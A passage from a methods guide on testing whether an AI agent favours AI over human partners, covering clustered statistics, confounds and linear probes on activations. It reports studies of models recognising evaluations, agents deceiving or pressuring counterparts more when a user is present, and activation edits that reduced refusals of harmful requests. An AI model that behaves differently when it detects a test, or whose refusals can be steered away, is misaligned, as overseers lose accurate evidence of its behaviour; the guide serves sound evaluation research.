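All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. But developers often write a few dozen scenarios and make several variations of each, and an agent that favours AI partners in one variation will probably do so in the others. Suppose the 400 pairs come from 40 scenarios with ten variations each, and the correlation between scores within a scenario is 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, the standard error rises to 3.5 points, and the 95% interval widens to about 1 to 15, which only narrowly excludes a gap of zero.

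The effect can be even larger in real tests. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Treating the scenario as the unit of analysis fixes this. For example, *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related items. Repeated runs of a pair belong in the same group too, so ten runs of 400 pairs don't give 4,000 independent results.

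Messages by the same writer also form a group. If one person wrote all the human-sounding messages, the gap might reflect that person's habits rather than how the agent treats people in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) addressed a similar problem by using two names for each demographic group, which helps separate a reaction to one name from a reaction to the group. Two is the minimum, and the developers would do better to recruit many writers and use several AI models.

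### Multiple comparisons

Developers who test several resources, languages and versions of an agent can end up making 20 comparisons. Even if partner type never matters, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests reaches the usual 5% threshold. Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the results from strongest to weakest. The strongest must have a p-value below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The 52-to-20 split would pass even as one of 20 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those the developers report. With either method, the correction has to cover every comparison they made, including those they leave out of the report.

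If the developers instead claim equivalence, meaning that the gap is within tolerance for every resource, every test must pass. Extra tests then make a false claim less likely, so the developers don't need to correct for multiple tests. They do need more data, because the claim fails if even one test fails by chance.

### When the swap changes more than partner type

**The agent may not believe the label.** This makes a real effect look smaller. For example, if a label changes the sharing rate by 10 points only when the agent believes it, and the agent believes it in 60% of episodes, the measured gap will be 6 points. The developers can find out how often the agent doubts the label by asking copies of it, but they should still report the gap for all episodes first. If the agent doubts one label more than the other, dropping the episodes where it had doubts would leave two sets of situations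 that no longer match.

**The rewrite may change tone or competence.** A message rewritten to sound human may also make its sender seem friendlier, or less sure of what they need. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt changes other features of the text along with the intended one. In 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. They also reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, comparing the original edits with paraphrases that altered about as much text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold.

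The same method found a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect. In a partner swap, placebo swaps serve the same purpose as these paraphrases, but a placebo with the same tone as the original can't show how the agent reacts to a change of tone. The developers should therefore also ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to rate each message for warmth, clarity and competence. They should then rewrite the pairs whose ratings differ.

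**A human partner may imply a human observer.** A human partner will see what the agent does, while perhaps no one will if the partner is an AI, so a gap in cooperation might reflect how the agent behaves when someone is watching. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that human presence can matter even when the partner stays the same. They ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using seven games and eight language models. In some, the agent's user, played by another language model, was available during the talks. In others, the agent had only written instructions.

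| The agent's user | Change in the agent's payoff | Agents that misled or improperly pressured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | 2.6% |
| Present, but replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 3.7% |
| Present and took part | +13.7% | 5.5% |

The last column also includes agents that offered terms outside the scope of the deal. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the difference between 2.6% and 5.5%. The agents behaved worse with a user present, whereas people often behave better when someone is watching, so developers can't assume that an observer effect favours human partners. The evidence is indirect because the user was on the agent's own side and agents with a user present had to ask for preferences that the other agents received in their instructions.

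To test whether the agent is responding to a human partner or to being observed, the developers can add two kinds of episodes. In one, the partner is an AI and a person silently watches. In the other, the partner is human but the agent has reason to think that nobody will review its decision. If the agent responds to a silent observer as strongly as it does to a human partner, observation probably explains the gap in cooperation.

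### When the test misses a real gap

A scenario can be too bare to bring out the behaviour, as in a hiring study where realistic details revealed a bias that simpler prompts had not. It can also make sharing too easy. If computing time is plentiful, the agent may share with everyone, which would hide even a strong preference. The developers should include requests that the agent grants about half the time, and add the deadlines, competing users and earlier messages that it would see in real use.

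The developers can also create a gap on purpose to check that the test detects it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for harmful behaviour. He trained copies of two small language models on medical advice, varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful, and checked whether his test questions detected the change. For a partner swap, the developers could instruct or train a copy of the agent to favour AI partners slightly, then confirm that the 400 pairs reveal the preference.

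One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its own training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Reasoning might similarly hide an agent's preference between partners, so the developers should run the swap with reasoning both on and off if anyone might deploy the agent with reasoning off.

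### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may treat human and AI partners equally because it infers that the test measures fairness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether an interaction came from a benchmark or a live system. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored higher than the older ones.

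These scores show what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That limit assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This does not show that the models act on the distinction.

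Test recognition can also create a false gap if one version of an episode looks more like a test than the other. The source of a text affects how test-like it seems. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated real conversations involving Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than conversations involving other AI systems. The developers can ask copies of the agent whether each episode is a test, and compare the answers for the human-sounding and AI-sounding versions. If the answers differ, they should rewrite the episodes until the answers match.

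They can then compare the gap in the most test-like episodes with the gap in the least test-like ones. In a similar comparison, Kaplan found as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, though he could not rule out an effect. If the gap is larger in the least test-like episodes, the average over all 400 pairs probably understates the gap in real use. In that case, the developers should rebuild the pairs from real requests, changing only the wording that signals partner type.

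## Training a linear probe for partner type

The swap in the invented example showed that the agent shares less when messages sound human, but it could be reacting to the wording without registering what kind of partner wrote it. A linear probe can show whether the agent's activations contain partner type. Developers can train one in four steps:

1. **Record the activations.** Run the agent on episodes where the partner's type is known, and save its internal state just before it decides.
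2. **Choose where to look.** In a language model, this means picking layers and positions in the text. In a recurrent agent, it means picking time steps.
3. **Fit a regularised logistic regression** that predicts partner type from the saved activations.
4. **Test it on partners, topics and writing styles that were absent from training.**

### Which activations to record

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long.

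The last token before the decision is the natural place to start probing, because the model computes its choice from there. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a similar setup to predict whether an agent will fail at a task. The researchers cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns and saved the activations of the last token it had written, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of a 40-layer model. They replayed the exact stored tokens, which is sensible because even a small change in the text changes the activations.

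Developers should also record the model's activations at the last token of each partner message. A language model can look back at earlier tokens, so it may store partner type there and retrieve it only when it decides how to act. If the agent reasons in writing before it acts, developers should record activations both before and after the reasoning. The reasoning might include a remark such as "this seems to be a person", and a probe trained on later tokens might detect only that remark.

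The recording has to stop before the agent acts, because if the agent treats the two types differently, its action is evidence of its partner's type. Even then, the activations may already reflect the coming choice. In the invented example, a probe that predicted "AI" whenever the agent was about to share, and "human" otherwise, would be right in 432 of 800 episodes, or 54%, which is barely above chance. But if the agent shared with 90% of AI partners and 10% of human partners, the same probe would be 90% accurate.

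A recurrent agent is simpler to probe because its memory at each step is a single list of numbers. For a language model, developers usually fit one probe per layer and compare them. They should choose the layer using a set-aside part of the training data. If they instead pick the best of 40 layers by test score, that score will look good partly by luck.

### Fitting the probe

Let h be the list of activations from one episode, after subtracting each activation's average over the training episodes and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe estimates the probability p that the partner is an AI:

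p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The term w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a weight. Adding the constant b gives a total, which σ turns into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 1.1 gives 75%, and −1.1 gives 25%.

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where N is the number of training episodes and yᵢ is 1 if the partner in episode i was an AI and 0 if it was human. The sum penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ controls how strongly.

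The penalty is important because a probe often has more weights than there are training episodes. With 4,096 activations and 512 episodes, some weighted sum of the activations will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Developers should choose λ using a held-out part of the training data, never the test results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of probe to predict whether a hidden state will help a model answer a question, and balances the two classes in training so that the probe can't do well by always predicting the more common one.

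The weight vector w is a direction in activation space. Moving the activations in this direction raises the predicted probability that the partner is an AI, and moving them at right angles to it leaves that probability unchanged. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a linear probe succeeds when it finds a hyperplane, a flat boundary that separates the two classes. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary.

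A linear probe can also fail because it was trained to detect the wrong property. The same paper discusses a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers first needed non-linear probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes worked once researchers redefined the property they were trying to detect. An agent might similarly store whether its partner is the same model as itself, rather than whether the partner is human or AI. If a probe for human versus AI fails, developers should also try one for same model versus different model.

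### Testing on new partners

Splitting the episodes at random can easily overstate a probe's accuracy. As with the classifiers that tested for cues, some writers and AI models should appear only in the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids a similar problem by splitting its data by question, so that no probe is tested on a chain of reasoning used to train it.

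Suppose ten human writers and ten AI models wrote the messages in the 400 pairs. Each writer is matched with one model, and each of these ten duos covers the same 40 requests. The developers set aside two duos and eight requests. They train the probe on the 256 pairs that involve none of these (8 duos × 32 requests) and test it on the 16 pairs that combine a set-aside duo with a set-aside request. They leave out the other 128 pairs because each shares either a duo or a request with the test set. Dividing the duos and the requests into five groups each gives 25 such splits, which together test every pair once.

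Using the messages they had rewritten to equal length, they might get these results:

| What is new in the test episodes | Probe accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the split is random | 93% |
| Requests | 90% |
| Writers and AI models | 80% |
| Requests, writers and AI models | 78% |

Most of the drop from 93% to 78% comes from changing the writers and models, so the probe had partly learned to recognise individual ones. The developers should report the 78%.

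Researchers should also hold out whole writing styles from the training data. If every human in that data writes casually and every AI writes formally, the probe may learn to detect formality rather than partner type. Testing it on people who write formally and on AI systems told to write casually would reveal this.

### Why labelled prompts make poor training data

The easiest way to collect training data is to tell the agent that its partner is human in half the episodes and an AI in the other half. But the probe can then score almost perfectly by detecting traces of the words "human" and "AI" in the activations, so it may be useless when nobody tells the agent what its partner is.

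Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters infer about their users, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and whether the user means harm. For one set of probes, they built 15,000 prompts that each began with a greeting and a cue about the user, followed by an unrelated task. For another, they used natural conversations, which they labeled by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user, rotating the order of the options, and taking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

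The table shows the range of macro-F1 scores across the three models for probes trained on their hidden states. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, so common answers don't dominate.

| Training data | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Probes trained on prompts with explicit cues were nearly perfect on other such prompts but poor on natural conversations. Some of this drop may come from a mismatch in labels, because the researchers chose the labels for the explicit prompts, while the labels for the natural conversations reflect the model's own beliefs. But probes trained on natural conversations lost at most 0.14 when tested on explicit prompts, despite the same mismatch, so the training data probably explain most of the difference.

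Holmov and colleagues mainly aimed to extract a compact description of the user. They trained a linear map to compress a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers, and a second map to insert those numbers into another copy of the model. The copy was given a question about the user but not the conversation. They adjusted the maps until the copy answered as the original did, so the 128 numbers had to contain what the original had inferred. The training and test data came from about 58,000 real chats and adversarial prompts. Probes on the 128 numbers came within 4 percentage points of the macro-F1 of probes on the full activations, which were 32 times as long. Editing the numbers in one model to make the user seem benign reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

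The 13 attributes did not include whether the user is human or AI, but the method suggests a second way to label episodes. Developers can train one probe to predict the partner's actual type, which shows whether the activations contain that information. They can train another to predict the type that a copy of the agent names when asked, which is closer to what the agent believes. Episodes where the agent guesses wrong are the most useful for distinguishing the two probes.

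### Training on matched pairs

Cue-swapped pairs are better training data because they don't label the partner as human or AI, and both versions in a pair share the same request and history. A probe therefore can't succeed by learning that people and AI systems tend to ask about different things.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, used a similar contrast to find how a language model represents the role of a user. They had the model reflect on 720 conversations twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, then subtracted the average activations for the assistant from those for the user. Whatever the two reflections had in common, such as the topic, largely cancelled out. For the 400 pairs, the equivalent calculation is

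v = (1/400) Σ (hᵢ,AI − hᵢ,human).

This difference in means needs no fitting and gives developers a second direction to compare with w.

Matched conversations can also isolate a signal related to behaviour. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations with and without demographic cues in five language models. The change in a model's activations correlated with the change in its recommendations, at up to 0.87.

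Matching removes only what the two versions share, though. Jeong and colleagues found that their user direction pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits they examined, most strongly from being accommodating, rational and cooperative. The similarities were modest, but they suggest that a direction for "human" could partly be a direction for "less cooperative". Developers can check this by training a second probe on the same activations to predict how likely the partner is to share, much as Sobotka and colleagues did for an opponent's strategy. If the two probes have nearly the same direction, the agent may be tracking how cooperative it expects its partner to be, and partner type only as a by-product.

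### Following the probe over an interaction

An agent's representation of its partner may form gradually, so developers can apply the probe after every message and plot the estimated probability that the partner is an AI.

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a linear probe for persuasion on a small language model's activations, using roughly 100 synthetic dialogues in which persuasion succeeded and 100 in which it failed. They then applied it turn by turn to real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one failed attempt, the estimated chance of success fell sharply when the person being asked refused. It rose again on turns 19 and 20, when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!", because the probe scored friendliness as persuasion. Across all the human conversations, the probe worked best in the middle and poorly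 during greetings and goodbyes.

A partner-type probe that learned to treat politeness as a sign of AI could mislabel a human's courteous farewell as an AI's. Developers can reduce this risk by training the probe on messages from every stage of an interaction, not just the last one before the decision.

Researchers also have to choose between training one probe for the whole interaction and training a new probe for each point in it. A single probe measures the same quantity throughout, so its output can show when the agent's state changes. Separate probes show how much information about partner type is available at each point, but each may find a different direction in the agent's activations, so rising accuracy across them doesn't show that the agent is building up a single estimate.

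By the third message, an episode with a wordy AI may have used many more tokens than one with a person, so a probe could detect the agent's position in the text instead of the partner type. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns. Developers can compare a partner-type probe with the same kind of baseline.

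After each message, developers can also ask a copy of the agent whether its partner is human or AI, then discard the copy. They can see whether the answers change when the probe's output does. In one version of their test, Choi and colleagues similarly had one language model chat with another and guess its identity after each turn, without asking about it directly.

### A probe for partners' skills

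Mon-Williams and colleagues provide the most complete example of probing an agent for a hidden property of its partner. They used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents prepare and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve, because the researchers made them wait up to ten steps between actions. The main agent, a recurrent network, couldn't see these speeds and earned reward only for soup. It could decide which task its partner worked on, so working out what its partner was good at would help it earn more.

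The researchers compared this agent with one that had trained with a single partner and one that had trained with many partners but couldn't direct them. They ran each kind of agent for 4,600 episodes, using 20 random seeds to vary the starting state for each combination of 46 partners and five kitchen layouts.

For each episode, the researchers averaged the agent's memory states from the start up to a given step. They trained linear probes on these averages to predict the partner's speed at one task or the other, with separate probes for different steps. They trained each probe on 16 of the 20 seeds for each combination of speeds and tested it on the other four. They scored the probes with a "distance-aware" accuracy, which presumably gives some credit for near misses.

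At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three kinds of agent as they interacted with their partners. It rose most for the main agent, less for the agent trained with a single partner, and least for the agent that couldn't direct its partners. The main agent also made more soup than the single-partner agent and more reliably assigned partners to the task they did faster.

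Having a use for the information thus seems to matter more than meeting many kinds of partner. The researchers saw a similar effect when they varied the main agent's speed. When the agent was too fast, it needed its partner less and learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

#### Changing the partner halfway

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner during the episode without resetting the agent's memory. Half of the training episodes included a switch at an unpredictable time. The test used three layouts and 600-step episodes. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and after 300 steps the researchers replaced it with one that had the opposite strengths.

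The agent adapted by assigning the new partner mostly to serving, whereas it had assigned the old one mostly to ingredients, and soup production recovered. The researchers also plotted the agent's memory states with UMAP, a method that places similar states close together on a two-dimensional map. After the switch, the states moved to the region they occupied when the agent worked with the second kind of partner throughout.

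The paper did not report linear probes for this experiment, and the averages used for its other probes would respond slowly to a change of partner. A hundred steps after the change, three-quarters of the steps in an average taken from the start would still be from the old partner. Developers who want to detect a change should probe the latest state or a short window of recent steps.

Developers can apply the same idea to partner type by writing an episode in which the first three messages sound human and the next three sound like an AI, then measuring how quickly the probe's output changes. If it doesn't change, the agent may still represent the partner as human, or the probe may be detecting something other than partner type.

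#### What limits the result

Splitting the data by seed put the same 46 partners in both the training and test sets, so only the starting states were new in testing. The probes might have learned to recognise particular combinations of speeds, and the results don't show that they could decode the speed of a partner they weren't trained on. A stricter test would have held out some of the 46 partners from training.

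The agent trained with a single partner had never needed to tell partners apart, yet the probes could partly read partners' speeds from its memory. A slow partner leaves the kitchen in a different state from a fast one, and a network with memory will retain some trace of that difference. Above-chance accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an agent learned to model its partner.

In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on 1,600 episodes to identify which opponent an agent was facing, then tested them on 400 others. As a baseline, they also probed an untrained network with random weights. In all three games, the classifiers identified the opponent better from the trained networks than from the untrained one, and in a simplified form of poker they could tell almost nothing from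 the untrained network. Opponent identity is closer to partner type than speed is, but these networks were trained specifically to model opponents, whereas the Overcooked agent had learned only from its reward.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained each agent five times per layout and kept the run that earned the most reward. An agent from a typical run might encode less about its partner.

Most importantly, their probes measured a partner's skill, not whether it was human or AI, and every partner was a program. A partner's speed directly affects how much soup the agent can make, but whether the partner is human may not affect the reward. If it doesn't, training would be unlikely to make the agent encode partner type.

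Their third experiment still suggests that removing the obvious signs of partner type may not hide it from an agent. The agents could see only their own square of the kitchen and what they were holding, and their partners ranged from competent to erratic. Agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The agents trained with varied partners had apparently adapted to partners they couldn't see, using only the effects of those partners' actions.

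### The nearest work on language models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a linear probe that distinguishes human from AI partners in a cooperation task. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) has the closest result, using activations to separate a model's own writing from people's.

The researchers had four language models summarize 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences each, and used the BBC's own summaries for comparison. Such short summaries leave little room for differences in length or style. The researchers then ran each model on both kinds of summary and averaged its activations at one layer near the middle over all the tokens. They separated the two kinds with linear discriminant analysis, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold, much like logistic regression.

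Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, serves as a baseline. A model's own writing should have lower perplexity than a person's. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Method | With the original prompt | Summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on activations | 99.8–100 | 98.6–100 |
| Perplexity | 97.1–99.7 | 32–52 |

The activations worked with or without the prompt that had produced the summary, but perplexity worked only when the model could also see that prompt. Classifiers trained on some kinds of news also did well on other kinds. Performance was similar at almost every layer after the first.

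This is strong evidence that a classifier can use a language model's activations to distinguish AI from human text, even in passages of a sentence or two. But the models were only reading, with no partner and no decision to make. The researchers also didn't compare their classifier with one trained directly on the words. A word-based classifier might have done as well if BBC journalists have a recognisable house style.

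All the AI text in each comparison came from the same model that read it, so the classifier may have learned to detect that model's own writing rather than AI writing in general. A cooperating agent will usually meet other models too. Before developers rely on a similar probe for partner type, they should train it on messages from several families of AI model and test it on a family left out of training.

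## Checking what the probe's accuracy shows

A probe can score well even if the agent has not inferred whether its partner is human or AI. The probe may have memorised its training examples, or it may detect a cue such as message length, which almost any network would encode when processing the text. Suppose the developers train a probe on the original messages, whose lengths still differ, and it predicts partner type with 91% accuracy for new requests from new writers and AI models. To interpret that score, they need to know how accurate a probe could be by memorising and how accurate simpler methods could be without the agent.

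### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation by giving probes a task that only memorisation could solve. The real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get the labels right only by learning which word goes with which label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

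| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

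Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that this control is harder to apply to properties of whole sentences than to properties of single words. The same difficulty arises here because partner type is a property of a whole episode. If the developers shuffle the labels among episodes, a probe tested on new episodes will score about 50% however much it can memorise. The random label has to belong to something that recurs in the test episodes. For example, the developers could randomly assign each opening word to a class, so that every message beginning with "Hello" is in one class and every message beginning with "Could" is in the other. If a probe trained on these labels reaches 55%, the selectivity is 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36.

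Memorising words is then a poor explanation for the 91% accuracy. But high selectivity doesn't rule out shortcuts. A probe that detected only message length would do well on partner type and badly on the random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Developers who choose a layer by accuracy alone may therefore choose the one that makes word recognition easiest.

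### Untrained networks

A network with random weights preserves a lot of its input. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones and kept its trained word representations, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer. The untrained version had lower selectivity (20.6 points), which suggests that its probe relied more on recognising words.

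For a recurrent agent, the developers can run the same comparison with a copy whose weights are random. For an agent built on a language model, probing the same model before cooperation training is more informative. If a probe identifies partner type just as accurately in that earlier model, the training did not create the information, although it may have taught the agent to use it.

Belinkov describes a stricter control, in which researchers train a model on data where the property never varies, so learning it does not help the model with its task. Probes could sometimes predict the property from such a model anyway. The developers of a small agent could train a copy that meets only human partners, then probe it on episodes with both types. If the probe is equally accurate on the copy, its accuracy on the original agent is not evidence that the agent learned to tell partners apart.

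### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best prediction that a declared set of simple inputs allows, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best prediction that the model's full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

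Garg defines the scores as R², the share of a quantity's variation that a predictor explains. For categorical properties such as partner type, he uses accuracy instead. The ceiling still limits the probe, because the agent computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about the partner than the input does.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows an easy way to estimate a floor. The researchers were probing for unsafe prompts. Using their probe's training and test splits, they fitted logistic regressions to counts of words, of words and adjacent word pairs, and of sequences of three to five characters. They also tried the number of characters alone, then used the best of the four results as their baseline.

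In the invented example, the best such classifier reaches 88%. To estimate the ceiling, the developers train the strongest classifiers they can on everything the agent saw, and the best of these reaches 94%. The share of the headroom that the probe recovers is

(0.91 − 0.88) / (0.94 − 0.88) = 0.5.

Half the headroom is only 3 percentage points, or 24 of the 800 episodes. If only the probe is right in 56 episodes and only the word-count classifier is right in 32, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, assuming the episodes are independent. The probe could then have recovered anywhere from 12% to 88% of the headroom. Episodes by the same writer are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

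The ceiling is uncertain too, since a better classifier might always exist. If the true ceiling is 97%, the probe has recovered a third of the headroom rather than half. Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for most of the published language-model probes he re-examined, so he set it to 100%, which can only lower the share. In the example, a 100% ceiling would give a share of 25%.

The result also depends on which simple inputs the developers choose. Message length alone predicted partner type with 84% accuracy, and the probe recovers 70% of the headroom above that floor. The stronger text classifier from the check on whether the partners were distinguishable scored 91%, the same as the probe, so there is no evidence yet that the activations contain information about partner type that a classifier couldn't get from the messages. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe's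 score and reporting a series of floors when no single choice is obvious.

Sometimes there is almost no headroom between the floor and the ceiling. If AI partners always wrote three times as much as people, length alone would identify them, and the floor would be as high as the ceiling. The ceiling would also be close to the floor if AI partners imitated people almost perfectly. In both cases the developers need different episodes, because no probe score could show that the agent had gone beyond the simple cue. The ratio also becomes erratic when the headroom is small, and Garg does not use it when the floor is well below chance.

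### Probes for users' age, gender, education and status

A well-known set of probes for properties of a chatbot's user shows most clearly why a floor matters. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. No suitable labelled conversations existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900, each with an imaginary user of a given age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They instructed the models to make each conversation reflect the user's attribute.

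Chen and colleagues trained linear probes at two points in the text. For one set, they added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot began to state the user's age or another attribute, and probed its last token. For the other, they probed the end of the user's last message. The probes' accuracy generally rose with depth in the network, which the researchers took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up information from the raw text.

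Garg trained classifiers on the same conversations using only counts of words and short character sequences.

| Attribute | Probe after the added sentence | Probe on the user's last message | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Every score in the first column of results lies within the 95% interval around the score for wording, and every score in the second column is below the score for wording. The argument from depth doesn't show that the probes detect more than wording, because later layers might only be rearranging the same cues into a form that is easier to decode with a linear probe.

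The word-count classifiers partly detected the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained them on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations about education.) Developers who ask a language model to write their human-sounding messages risk the same problem, because the model may exaggerate whatever it associates with people.

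The reanalysis shows that these accuracies don't establish that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user, though it may still build one. The imaginary users revealed their age in nearly every conversation, so a chatbot that had inferred it would have produced much the same scores.

It also does not affect a separate experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed the chatbot's activations along the directions their probes had found. The chatbot had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were none. Pushing along the directions from the users' last messages changed the answers as intended for 93–100% of the questions, compared with 80–93% for the other set of directions. The less accurate probes therefore gave better control over the chatbot, which is another reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of what a model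 uses.

### Making the cue point the wrong way

A floor shows that a probe could be relying on a surface cue. To find out whether it is, researchers build test cases in which the cue and the property don't match.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that classifiers that use activations to detect harmful requests had mostly learned how such requests are typically phrased. On held-out requests from the datasets used in training, the classifiers were at least 98% accurate, but simple classifiers based on how often each word appears usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled 63–92% of these requests as harmful. When the researchers also paraphrased some of the innocent requests, accuracy on those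 rose to 83–100%.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a two-by-two design that is easy to adapt to partner type. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect whether a language model was being tested, but their test prompts looked like exam questions and their ordinary prompts looked like chat. Devbunova added ordinary requests rewritten as exam questions, and informal prompts taken from a test set. She also trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label.

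| Prompts that the probe classified as tests | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, informal | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, informal | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect format, even though Devbunova had matched the main training prompts for length. Her second probe did much better, but all its informal test prompts came from a single dataset, which also supplied its training examples. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset, so the result needs checking with prompts from a new source.

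Some probes pass this kind of test. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four language models to predict what a request would require, such as looking something up or changing a record. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request already contained the number it asked for. The probes beat the best text-based classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points on these requests, so they were relying on more than the wording that misled the classifier.

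For partner type, the developers can collect long and short messages in both formal and casual styles, with equal numbers of each kind from people and AI systems. Length and style then don't predict partner type, so a probe that used only those cues would be expected to score 50%.

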